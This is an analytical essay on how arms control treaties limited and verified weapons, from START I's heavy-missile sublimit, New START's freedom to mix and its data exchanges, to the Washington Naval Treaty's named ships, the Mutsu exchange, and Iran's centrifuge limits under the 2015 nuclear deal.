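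Under the sublimits, at most 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads could be on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. Neither side could deploy more than 154 heavy ICBMs. In practice this limit applied only to the Soviet SS-18, which the Scowcroft Commission had refused to equate with a small missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the Soviet Union had 308 heavy ICBMs and had to give up half of them.

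Without the sublimit, Moscow could have kept every SS-18 and made its reductions among older and smaller missiles. At ten warheads each, the 308 SS-18s counted as 3,080 warheads, well under the general ceiling of 4,900.

Article V of START I, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, banned the obvious ways of getting around the sublimit. Neither side could build a new type of heavy ICBM, make an existing type heavier or more powerful, put heavy ICBMs on mobile launchers, or convert other silos to hold them. Each side could build new silos for them only to replace ones it had eliminated.

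Nor could an owner lower the number of warheads attributed to a heavy missile. START I allowed this for some other types, up to a total of 1,250 warheads, and it is known as downloading. If Moscow could have downloaded its SS-18s on paper, it could have used the freed warheads elsewhere under the ceiling while keeping missiles able to carry ten again. For the types that owners could download, removing more than two warheads meant destroying the platform that held them and fitting a new one. (For the American Minuteman III, any downloading required this.)

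Moscow still decided which 154 SS-18s to keep, and presumably kept the newest. This mattered much less than letting it choose whether to eliminate SS-18s or other missiles would have.

### Treaties that banned a whole type

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 310 to 3,400 miles, or about 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban lasted until 2019, according to The Washington Times (2026). As with any total ban, neither country could choose which of the prohibited missiles to eliminate, and a single one remaining after the elimination deadline would have been a violation.

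An owner could still keep or build missiles just outside the banned class, such as those launched from ships and aircraft, so disputes about a ban are likely to be about which missiles it covers. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, while Russia maintained that the missile's range was below the banned range.

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead, but not the rest of each side's strategic force. Russia would have had to eliminate all its SS-18s. It could have kept 105 SS-19s, smaller missiles that carried six warheads each, if it reduced them to one warhead each.

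The ban would have been expensive for Russia. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia would have had to deploy more than 800 ICBMs, 13 submarines and 78 bombers to reach 3,000 warheads. Russia had planned to build up to 30 of its new single-warhead SS-27s a year but was adding fewer than ten. Banning a type of weapon therefore also determines how much its owner must spend on replacements to stay at its ceiling.

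START II never entered into force. Russia repudiated it on 14 June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*.

### The clauses on composition and structure

By then Presidents Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty. Article I, as printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, lets each party determine the "composition and structure" of its strategic forces, subject only to the aggregate limit on warheads. Article II of New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on further reductions) uses the same words but describes this choice as a right.

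The Moscow Treaty also let each side decide what to count, because it didn't define a strategic nuclear warhead. The United States counted only warheads that it considered "operationally deployed". It left out those that could go on two submarines in overhaul, on bombers assigned to conventional units, and on four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional weapons. Those four submarines alone had room for nearly 800 warheads. The Congressional Research Service calculated that counting all the warheads these systems could carry would have brought the U.S. total to nearly 4,000, against a ceiling of 2,200.

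The Moscow Treaty's ceiling was also due to apply on only one day, 31 December 2012, when the treaty would expire. Until then, either side could slow, stop or reverse its reductions. The ceiling never took effect, because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011.

New START restored a common definition, counting the warheads actually on each missile and counting each nuclear bomber as one warhead. Pifer calls the bomber rule somewhat arbitrary. Neither side kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, so there was no actual load to count.

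### Arguments over the freedom to mix

In February 2002, Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he saw no reason to dictate Russia's forces by law and thought it imprudent to "set in stone the level and type of U.S. nuclear capabilities". The Bush administration also didn't want to pay to destroy launchers that it could use for conventional weapons, and it wanted to be able to put warheads back on its missiles if conditions warranted.

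Pifer gives three reasons why the New START negotiators kept what he calls the "freedom to mix". After the Cold War, neither side felt it needed to influence the makeup of the other's force. The SS-18s were ageing and the plant that had built them was now in Ukraine, so he expected Russia to give up heavy missiles. Russia had also built mobile ICBMs more slowly than American negotiators had feared in 1991.

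Russia gained from this freedom too, since putting several warheads on one missile is cheaper than building several missiles. In two scenarios outlined by the Congressional Research Service, Russia could hold 2,064 warheads if it built 30 ICBMs a year with three warheads on each, and would have 1,624 if it built ten single-warhead missiles a year.

Russia nevertheless argued against much of this freedom in the negotiations of 2002. It wanted cuts that were "radical, real, and irreversible". It proposed counting each missile as carrying its maximum number of warheads, so that a country could lower its total only by destroying delivery vehicles. It also wanted the removed warheads to be eliminated. The United States correctly replied that earlier treaties hadn't required anyone to destroy warheads.

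The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* describes a bargain in which Moscow gave way on guaranteed destruction and the United States remained free to decide what to do with the warheads it removed. General Yuriy Baluyevskiy of the Russian General Staff hoped to reopen the matter in the treaty's implementation commission, but those discussions never took place.

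Russia's objection was serious. Pifer estimated that under New START the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months by reloading missiles it had kept. He considered this an advantage, a hedge in case Russia cheated. For Russia, it meant that the United States could undo most of its reduction faster than Russia could build missiles in response. Russia was still making this complaint after the treaty ended. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, blamed the failure to extend New START on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He was apparently referring to this same reserve.

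Pifer's forecast about heavy missiles has not held up, because Russia later developed a new one, the Sarmat. START I would have prohibited the missile, but that treaty expired in December 2009 and New START had no such ban. American negotiators had seen no reason to use bargaining power on a weapon they thought was disappearing. That was sensible given what they knew, but it means that freedom to mix rested partly on a guess about what the other side would build.

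### How the parties kept the list current

Both START treaties had far more detailed lists than the CFE Treaty's annual exchange of conventional data. They worked roughly as follows.

1. Build the initial database. START I came with a memorandum that listed each side's limited items by category, using data from September 1990. The parties exchanged exact coordinates and site diagrams separately, and couldn't publish them without agreement.
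2. Add new items at a fixed moment. Under New START, a missile went on the list when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine was launched.
3. Report events. The parties notified each other when delivery vehicles entered or left service, and when bombers moved. These messages averaged five to six a day according to the Russian International Affairs Council, which makes about 2,000 a year. They went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent communication offices in each country. START I required the other side to acknowledge each message within an hour.
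4. Exchange the whole database again every six months. This gave both sides a complete list to compare with the notifications since the last one. The totals usually became public too.
5. Track individual items. Missiles carried unique identifiers, which work like serial numbers. Inspectors who read one could match the missile in front of them to an entry on the list, making it harder to show them the same missile at two sites.
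6. Inspect the current list. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Type One inspections, at missile, submarine and air bases, checked the numbers of weapons and the warheads on deployed missiles. Type Two inspections covered storage and other sites, conversions and eliminations, and places that the owner had taken off the list.
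7. Deal with new types. An owner had to exhibit each new type so that the other side could learn to recognise it. If one side thought that an entirely new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise this in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing body, but it had no veto.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, as saying that both sides had grown used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". The negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape.

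Under START I, a party could estimate the other's attributed warheads largely by counting launchers from satellites and multiplying. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its attributed number. New START counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles, which, as Pifer notes, satellites can't see. This count was more accurate, but it depended more on inspectors being allowed onto the bases.

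### What elimination left behind

Under START I an owner could eliminate a launcher and keep the missile. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, an official commentary, describes the procedure for a silo:

- The owner gave 30 days' notice and moved missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away.
- It removed or destroyed the door, then dug out the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blew it up to a depth of at least six.
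- It had 180 days to finish, and had to leave the hole open for another 90 so that satellites could see it.

No inspector had the right to attend. The missile removed from the silo became a "non-deployed" missile, and START I did not limit the number of non-deployed missiles of this kind. If the owner wanted to eliminate the missile, it could use any method that made the missile inoperable and then notify the other side. The owner could keep the warheads whether or not it eliminated the missile.

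Counting launchers made sense for silo missiles, because a missile without a silo can't be fired and a new silo is hard to hide. It made less sense for mobile missiles, which trucks can carry away. For these, inspectors read each missile's identifier, measured it and watched the owner burn or blow up its rocket stages. The owner could still salvage the guidance electronics and the warheads.

Owners also had to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis of a road-mobile launcher, and could not reattach the piece. The ban on reattachment came from experience with the INF Treaty. Soviet crews had eliminated launchers for the SS-23, a shorter-range missile, and then welded pieces back on.

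The next table compares what each side had given up with what it still had in July 2009, shortly before START I expired. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Retired or taken out of nuclear service | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 Peacekeeper and 50 Minuteman III ICBMs; 4 Trident submarines, converted to carry cruise missiles; 47 B-1 bombers | 450 Minuteman III ICBMs; 14 Trident submarines with 24 missile tubes each; 141 B-52H and 18 B-2 bombers |
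| Russia | 204 of 308 heavy ICBMs, and many other missiles and submarines | 104 SS-18, 120 SS-19, 176 SS-25 and 65 SS-27 ICBMs; 14 submarines; 76 bombers |

Both sides retired some of their most powerful weapons. Russia was 50 below its heavy-missile sublimit because it was retiring its aging SS-18s faster than the treaty required. The United States gave up the Peacekeeper, which counted as eight warheads, while a Minuteman III counted as one to three. It had planned this cut for START II and went ahead after that treaty was abandoned. Both behaved partly like the owner that finds its Xs a burden and gives them up first.

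The official count also overstated what was deployed. The United States had 5,916 warheads under START I's rules in 2009 but deployed about 2,200, according to Pifer. Russia had 3,897 under the same rules and probably deployed 2,600 to 2,700. Much of the difference for the United States came from empty places on missiles, emptied silos that the Air Force had not destroyed, and tubes on the four converted submarines. START I kept counting these because the United States could have used them again.

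#### The dispute over conversions

New START relaxed this rule. A bomber or launch tube stopped counting once its owner had converted it to be unusable for nuclear weapons, and the owner didn't have to cut it up. The United States relied on this to reach its ceiling, disabling 56 submarine tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines, and converting 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use.

On 5 February 2018, the deadline for the reductions, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia's foreign ministry objected that it couldn't confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. Including the 97 converted tubes and bombers would have raised the American total to 897. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements.

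Russia could check the conversions to some extent, because the treaty required an exhibition of the first converted item of each type and allowed inspectors to examine others. The disagreement was over what these checks could prove. An inspector can see that a tube has been altered, but it is much harder to establish how long it would take to reverse the work, especially on a submarine whose other 20 tubes are still in use. Cutting the tube section out of the hull, as START I required, leaves less room for dispute.

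Pifer's estimate implies that the United States could have added about 1,500 warheads by reloading missiles it was entitled to keep, whereas the disputed tubes could have added at most 448, at eight warheads per missile. Russia could challenge the tubes under the treaty's conversion rules, but it had no grounds to challenge the capacity for reloading, because New START limited the warheads a missile carried and not its spare capacity.

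### After New START

The two sides stopped exchanging data well before the treaty expired. They suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, but inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections in return, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

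The Russian International Affairs Council describes the notifications about bombers as the final straw for Moscow. Russia had to tell Washington where its bombers were while Ukraine was attacking their bases, apparently using American intelligence. A list detailed enough to verify a ceiling can also be used to choose targets, so countries will probably be less willing to maintain one in wartime.

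Russia said it would keep to New START's central limits, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* accepts that it did. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to them, without verification, for a year after the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no answer before the deadline.

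Nothing has replaced New START's data exchanges. "We just basically get nothing now," an analyst told The Washington Times on the eve of the treaty's expiry. Each side can still follow silos, submarines and bombers reasonably well with satellites and other intelligence. These sources are much less able to show how many warheads are inside each missile, so either side could begin reloading its missiles without the other being sure of it. Funding cuts at the State Department and the nuclear security and intelligence agencies have also left the United States with fewer people to work on a successor.

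Six months after New START expired, a source told Kommersant that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington wants a better agreement that includes China. In October 2026 Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi if they met at a summit in China in November, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks but said they would have to take British and French weapons into account. France had announced in March that it would no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

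## The Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped

New START let each side choose its own mix of weapons under a ceiling. The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 left its signatories much less choice, because it named the ships each navy could keep. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it to stop an expensive race to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (fast ships with guns as heavy as a battleship's).

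### The ratio and the lists

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by reading out what he wanted scrapped. His plan proposed scrapping 845,740 tons of American ships, 583,375 tons of British and 448,928 tons of Japanese, and halting new construction for ten years (Harding and Hughes, 1921, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). It measured a navy's strength by its capital-ship tonnage and started from what each navy already had.

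The final treaty kept most of this. The table draws on the official report by New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. Tonnage here means displacement, the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons and stores.

| | Ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Eventual ceiling (tons) | Ships planned for 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
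| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | Owner's choice |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | Owner's choice |

The treaty set ceilings for the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy had nothing to scrap at first and could later divide their tonnage among any number of ships.

Naming the ships to be scrapped limited the American fleet far more than the tonnage ceiling did. The United States was building 15 capital ships that would have totaled 618,000 tons. If the treaty had set only a ceiling of 525,000 tons, the United States could have finished about a dozen of them, kept the new battleship Maryland and scrapped everything older. It would then have had about 13 modern ships, whereas the treaty left it with three. Finishing the ships would have been expensive, but the government had already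 spent $332 million on the 15.

Hughes's plan credited Britain with giving up four unbuilt battlecruisers totaling 172,000 tons, or 29% of Britain's total reduction. According to a history published by Navy General Board, Britain had formally ordered them only weeks before the conference, as bargaining counters, and the Treasury never meant to pay for them. A party that expects to negotiate over what it will eliminate has a reason to add items it is willing to lose.

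### How a navy scrapped a battleship

The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets out two stages:

1. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to make each ship incapable of fighting. It removed or destroyed the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the ammunition, the fire-control instruments and the radio, along with either the conning tower and side armour or the main engines.
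2. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ship permanently, break it up, or convert it for use only as a target. Each navy could keep one target ship at a time.

The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect the scrapping, so governments relied on diplomats, the press and each other's announcements. According to Press Association's *Naval Armaments*, Hughes published a despatch from the US ambassador in Tokyo in December 1922, eight months before the treaty entered into force, reporting that Japan had stopped work on four unfinished capital ships and partly dismantled 11 others. When the 18 months allowed for scrapping ended, the US Navy Department sent the State Department a list of the ships it had scrapped and sold, according to Time.

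The treaty's verification was minimal, but it was probably enough for whole battleships. A ship of 20,000 tons or more is hard to hide in a harbour, and it is useless if it stays there. Naming the ships also removed any doubt about which ones had to be scrapped.

### Tables for replacing old ships

The treaty also scheduled what would happen to the listed ships over the next 20 years. A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and start building the successor after 17. With a few exceptions, no navy could start a successor before November 1931. A new ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16-inch calibre.

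FCDO (1924) reproduces the tables that applied these rules ship by ship. In 1934, for example, the United States would complete two ships begun in 1931 and scrap Florida, Utah and Wyoming. The three old ships totaled 69,650 tons and the two new ones could total 70,000, so the tonnage would hardly change. But the new ships could have 16-inch guns in place of the old ships' 12-inch guns. By 1942 every ship on the original American list would be gone, and the navy would have 15 newer ones.

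A note under the tables allowed a navy to change the order of scrapping once replacement began, provided it scrapped the stated number of ships each year. A navy could therefore keep a ship it preferred for a few more years, but it still had to scrap it eventually. The CFE Treaty gave owners much more freedom than this.

The parties kept the list current by notifying each other of the names of ships due for replacement, when work on new ships began and ended, and the new ships' dimensions. A navy could immediately replace a ship lost by accident. The treaty also called for a conference after eight years to consider technical changes.

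### The exchange over Mutsu

Hughes's first plan would have let each of the three largest navies keep one recently completed ship: Maryland for the United States, Hood for Britain and Nagato for Japan. Hughes listed Nagato's sister ship, Mutsu, for scrapping and described it as merely launched, but Japan had commissioned it on 24 October 1921, 19 days before he presented the plan.

Japan refused to give up Mutsu. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the chief Japanese delegate, cited intense feeling about the ship at home, according to the Australian and New Zealand Press Association. He was also arguing about the tonnage ratio. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from Hughes published by the U.S. State Department, quotes an announcement in which Kato claimed slightly more than 60% of the tonnage of the larger navies. Japan eventually accepted 60% but insisted on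 keeping Mutsu and offered to scrap the older Settsu instead.

The swap added only about 12,000 tons to Japan's fleet. In an official statement carried by Press Association's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes acknowledged that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable. The negotiators therefore turned to a second, cruder measure: whether a ship was designed before or after Jutland, the British-German naval battle of 1916. With Mutsu, Japan would have two post-Jutland ships, while the others would have one each.

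Hughes told Kato on 12 December that if Japan kept Mutsu, the United States and Britain would have to build. They spent the next two days settling what to build. Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, pointed out that Hood was a pre-Jutland design with later changes, and asked for two of the huge battlecruisers that Britain had just ordered. Hughes held him to 35,000 tons a ship. Hughes also wanted Britain to scrap the battlecruiser Tiger, but gave way.

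| | Gained | Gave up | Change in tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mutsu (33,800 tons, 16-inch guns) | Settsu (about 21,400 tons, 12-inch guns) | About +12,400 |
| United States | Colorado and West Virginia (32,600 tons each, 16-inch guns) | Delaware and North Dakota (20,000 tons each, 12-inch guns) | +25,200 |
| Britain | Two new ships, later Nelson and Rodney (up to 35,000 tons each, 16-inch guns) | King George V, Ajax and Centurion (23,000 tons each) and Thunderer (22,500 tons), all with 13.5-inch guns | −21,500 |

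(Mutsu's guns were in fact 41 centimetres across, or 16.1 inches, slightly over the treaty's limit.)

The countries changed some of these names before signing. The United States had planned to complete Colorado and Washington, but replaced Washington with West Virginia because it had spent more on West Virginia. Balfour had agreed that Britain would give up Erin after its new ships were complete. The signed treaty instead required Britain to give up Erin at once and let it keep Thunderer until the new ships were complete.

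#### What the exchange did to modern strength

The next table counts post-Jutland ships, with their 16-inch guns in brackets. The middle column shows the counts if Japan had kept Mutsu and the others had received nothing. Hood counts as one ship but adds no guns, since its guns were 15-inch.

| | First American plan | Mutsu kept, no compensation | Signed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 (8) | 1 (8) | 3 (24) |
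| Britain | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 3 (18) |
| Japan | 1 (8) | 2 (16) | 2 (16) |

Keeping Mutsu left Japan in a considerably weaker position against the United States than the first plan had offered. Under that plan, Japan would have had one modern ship to America's one. Instead it had two to America's three. Its modern tonnage would have been slightly more than America's, but ended up at 69% of it. Kato may still have thought the exchange worthwhile, since Japan cared about Mutsu and its older ships still had some value.

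The three fleets together came out stronger. Their total tonnage rose by only about 16,000 tons, but their modern tonnage rose from 107,600 to as much as 276,600. The other two powers could have asked Japan to scrap a second ship in exchange for keeping Mutsu. Instead, they added four modern ships of their own, which brought the number of exceptions to the list to five.

Austen Chamberlain defended this in Parliament for the British government, saying that Britain had no alternative to building two ships if it was to maintain the agreed ratios (Hansard, 1922). That was true if the ratio had to hold among new ships as well as in total. The first plan hadn't met that condition either, since it gave Japan and each of the other powers one modern ship.

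### What it takes to name the items

The main advantage of a named list is that an owner has to argue for the items it values most before anyone signs, when the others can still refuse or adjust their own forces. Japan had to ask to keep Mutsu, and its opponents could demand something in return, whereas an owner under the CFE Treaty could keep its best tanks without asking anyone.

Naming the ships worked because there were few of them. The five powers kept 70 between them, and three men could bargain over individual ships in a few meetings. Nobody could have done the same for the tens of thousands of tanks in the CFE Treaty, many of them practically identical.

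Naming the ships to be scrapped also requires each side to know roughly how good the other's ships are, and the negotiators did less well at this. American officers quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* thought Mutsu could do a little better than 23 knots. Its actual speed was about 26.5 knots, well above Maryland's 22. Everyone could see that Mutsu existed and roughly how large it was, but not how fast it was, which was an important part of its value.

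The same officers complained about two British light cruisers with four 15-inch guns each. The treaty's definition of a capital ship would have covered them, since they carried guns larger than 8 inches, but it applied only to ships built afterwards. The treaty covered existing ships only by name, and those two weren't on the list.

### Growth inside and outside the list

The treaty let owners add up to 3,000 tons to each named ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, such as thicker decks and underwater bulges to absorb torpedo explosions. Britain, Japan and the United States could not change the side armour or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns, apart from work already begun on the British ship Renown. France and Italy had more latitude. By 1943, with the treaty long expired, the Japanese ship Mutsu was about 6,300 tonnes heavier than when it was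 built, roughly twice the increase the treaty had allowed.

The treaty also let each power convert two of the hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States did this with Lexington and Saratoga, both on its scrapping list. The negotiators set generous ceilings on total carrier tonnage, allowing the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each, where Hughes had first proposed 80,000. They did not limit aircraft, because the American experts thought civilian types too easy to adapt for military use. Salmond immediately saw this as a problem, writing that the treaty restricted the battleship while leaving its most formidable future enemy free to grow.

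Cruisers were the larger gap in the following years. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. Hughes had wanted a combined ceiling for cruisers and destroyers, of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. Britain wouldn't accept a combined ceiling while other navies kept submarines. Salmond recounts that British delegates said their country had needed some 3,000 vessels in the war to deal with an average of nine or ten German submarines operating near its coasts at a time.

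Navies then began a new race to build cruisers, with the maximum permitted size as the standard design. A 1927 conference in Geneva tried and failed to extend the ceilings to cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers, the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with 8-inch guns, and they could not agree on how to count the small ships against the large ones.

### What London changed in 1930

The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed much of this gap. It put cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches in a separate category and allowed at most 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, which was in effect a sublimit on the most capable type. It also set tonnage ceilings for lighter cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept the new limits, so only three of the five navies were bound by them.

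For capital ships, the 1930 London Naval Treaty went back to naming the ships to be given up. It required the United States, Britain and Japan to remove a total of nine more from their battle fleets, which left them with 15, 15 and 9 ships, the levels the Washington tables had set for 1936. One entry let the United States choose whether to give up Arkansas or Wyoming.

The London treaty also suspended the Washington replacement tables. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, barred the parties from starting replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, though France and Italy could still build those they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. The Washington tables would have let the United States and Britain begin ten ships each from 1931 to 1936, and Japan six. The three countries thus put off up to 910,000 tons of new battleships,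 more than all the American tonnage that Hughes had offered to scrap in 1921.

The delay ended when the treaties did. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. The nine ships removed under the London treaty included the Japanese battlecruiser Hiei, which Japan was allowed to keep for training after taking out some of its guns, armour and boilers. Once the limits lapsed, Japan rebuilt it as a fast battleship, and it was back in the fleet by 1940.

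## Iran's centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran agreed a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect on 16 January 2016. The negotiators in Washington had few enough battleships to name each one, but Iran had nearly 20,000 uranium centrifuges, so the parties named a model instead. Iran could go on enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model and had to put nearly all of its more capable ones into storage.

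A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. Engineers measure a centrifuge's output by how much separation work it does in a year, in separative work units (SWU).

### One model kept, the others stored

The counts in the table come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) February 2015 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The last column follows the deal's technical annex, *Annex I*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) hosts.

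| Model | Natanz main plant | Natanz pilot plant | Fordow | Total | Allowed to produce enriched uranium from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 15,420 | 345 | 2,710 | 18,475 | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 1,008 | 164 | 0 | 1,172 | 0 |
| IR-4 | 0 | 199 | 0 | 199 | 0 |
| IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 16,428 | 723 | 2,710 | 19,861 | 5,060 |

Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at Fordow, an underground plant, but Iran agreed to keep all uranium out of the plant for 15 years. It could use up to 348 of these centrifuges to make stable isotopes of other elements.

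The 1,008 IR-2ms in the main plant had never enriched uranium. Iran had to move them to Hall B, the plant's empty second production hall, where the IAEA would monitor them continuously. The pilot plant's IR-2m and IR-4 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges, usually 160 to 175 in each) went to Hall B too once Iran had finished its tests.

For ten years Iran could keep testing advanced machines with uranium, but only in small numbers: one IR-5, up to 11 IR-4s, and small groups of IR-6s and IR-8s that could grow to about 30 of each after eight and a half years. It had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together afterwards, so its engineers could learn from the tests without adding to its stock of enriched uranium.

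Iran also needed approval from the Joint Commission, a body made up of the deal's parties, before building a prototype of any new centrifuge design. Under New START, by contrast, neither side could veto the other's new weapons.

### The cut by machines and by output

Comparing the cut in machines with the cut in capacity requires an estimate of each model's annual output. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* estimates that, in a full cascade, an IR-2m produces 3.67 SWU a year and an IR-4 produces 3.3. According to the Washington Institute, a think-tank, American officials put an IR-1's output at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU, while Iran put it at 0.66. The next table uses 0.9 for the IR-1, so one IR-2m counts as about four IR-1s. The table omits the 15 test machines of other models.

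| | Machines | Cut by count | SWU a year | Cut by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed before the deal | 19,846 | | 21,600 | |
| The deal's 5,060 IR-1s | 5,060 | 75% | 4,600 | 79% |
| Any 5,060, drawn at random (average) | 5,060 | 75% | 5,500 | 75% |
| Any 5,060, chosen by Iran | 5,060 | 75% | 8,300 | 62% |

The cut in capacity is larger than the cut in machines because the IR-2ms and IR-4s made up only 7% of the machines but 23% of the capacity, and the deal stopped all of them from producing. If it had simply capped the number of centrifuges, Iran could have kept every advanced machine, filled the remaining places with IR-1s and ended up with 1.8 times as much capacity. (Counting the 1,044 machines at Fordow as retained gives cuts of 69% by count and 75% by capacity. Using Iran's figure for the IR-1 raises the deal's 79% to about 81%.)

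This difference affects the breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Washington Institute estimates that this requires about 5,000 SWU of enrichment work. The permitted IR-1s would take 13 months, close to the American estimate of a year, while a set of centrifuges chosen by Iran would take about seven. Starting with enriched uranium would be faster, so the deal also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%.

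The size of the cut also depends heavily on the baseline. Only about 10,200 machines were enriching uranium before the deal: 9,156 in the main plant, 328 in the pilot plant and, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, 700 at Fordow. All were IR-1s, so by either measure, the deal cut what Iran was using by about half. Storing the IR-2ms removed Iran's quickest way of increasing production but did not reduce production at the time.

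The parties planned to switch later from counting centrifuges to measuring their capacity. For years 11 to 13, EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) sets out how they would measure each model's output and calculate Iran's installed capacity in SWU. Counting machines was good enough while Iran could run only one model, but it would have become misleading once Iran began to mix models.

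### Seals, spares and rotors

Verification combined a check on the machines with a check on the parts needed to build more:

1. Remove the excess. Iran began in October 2015. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that it took out 4,112 IR-1s at about 147 a day and 160 IR-2ms at about six a day.
2. Watch the store. The IAEA could use surveillance equipment and electronic seals that reported their own status, and inspectors could visit Natanz daily.
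3. Replace failures from stock. Once the IAEA had confirmed that an IR-1 had failed, Iran could swap it for a stored IR-1. It couldn't use the vacancy to install a better model.
4. Restrict new production. Iran could build IR-1s only if its spares fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were failing.
5. Track the rotors. Iran declared all its rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and its bellows, the flexible sections that join them. Inspectors counted and numbered them. They also monitored the equipment that makes these parts, an arrangement meant to last 20 years.

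Iran put about 12,200 IR-1 centrifuges into storage, more than two spares for each one it was allowed to run. With that many spares, Iran had no good reason to make new IR-1 rotors for years, so inspectors could treat any such production as a warning.

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued the day the deal took effect, confirmed that Iran had stored the excess machines at Natanz and that inspectors had verified the parts inventory. Iran took another year to clear the remaining equipment from Fordow. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (2017) announced that Iran had finished on time.

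### Machines that Iran had never declared

Inspectors could be confident about the machines Iran showed them. They had three ways of looking for others, each with a gap.

Environmental samples can reveal uranium at an undeclared site. But a centrifuge that has never held uranium presumably leaves no such trace, and the 1,008 IR-2ms show that Iran was willing to install machines long before using them.

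Inspectors could also track the rotors. If the declared inventory was complete and Iran made rotors only on the monitored equipment, it could not assemble a secret centrifuge without a numbered rotor going missing. However, the inventory began with Iran's own declaration, so numbering the listed parts could not reveal rotors that Iran had made earlier and not declared.

Finally, the IAEA could ask to visit an undeclared location if it gave its reasons in writing. If the two sides couldn't settle the matter within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise Iran on what to do, and Iran had three more to do it. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a request that all the others supported. Those 24 days were probably enough for Iran to move a few centrifuges, though perhaps not to clean up after enriching uranium with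 them.

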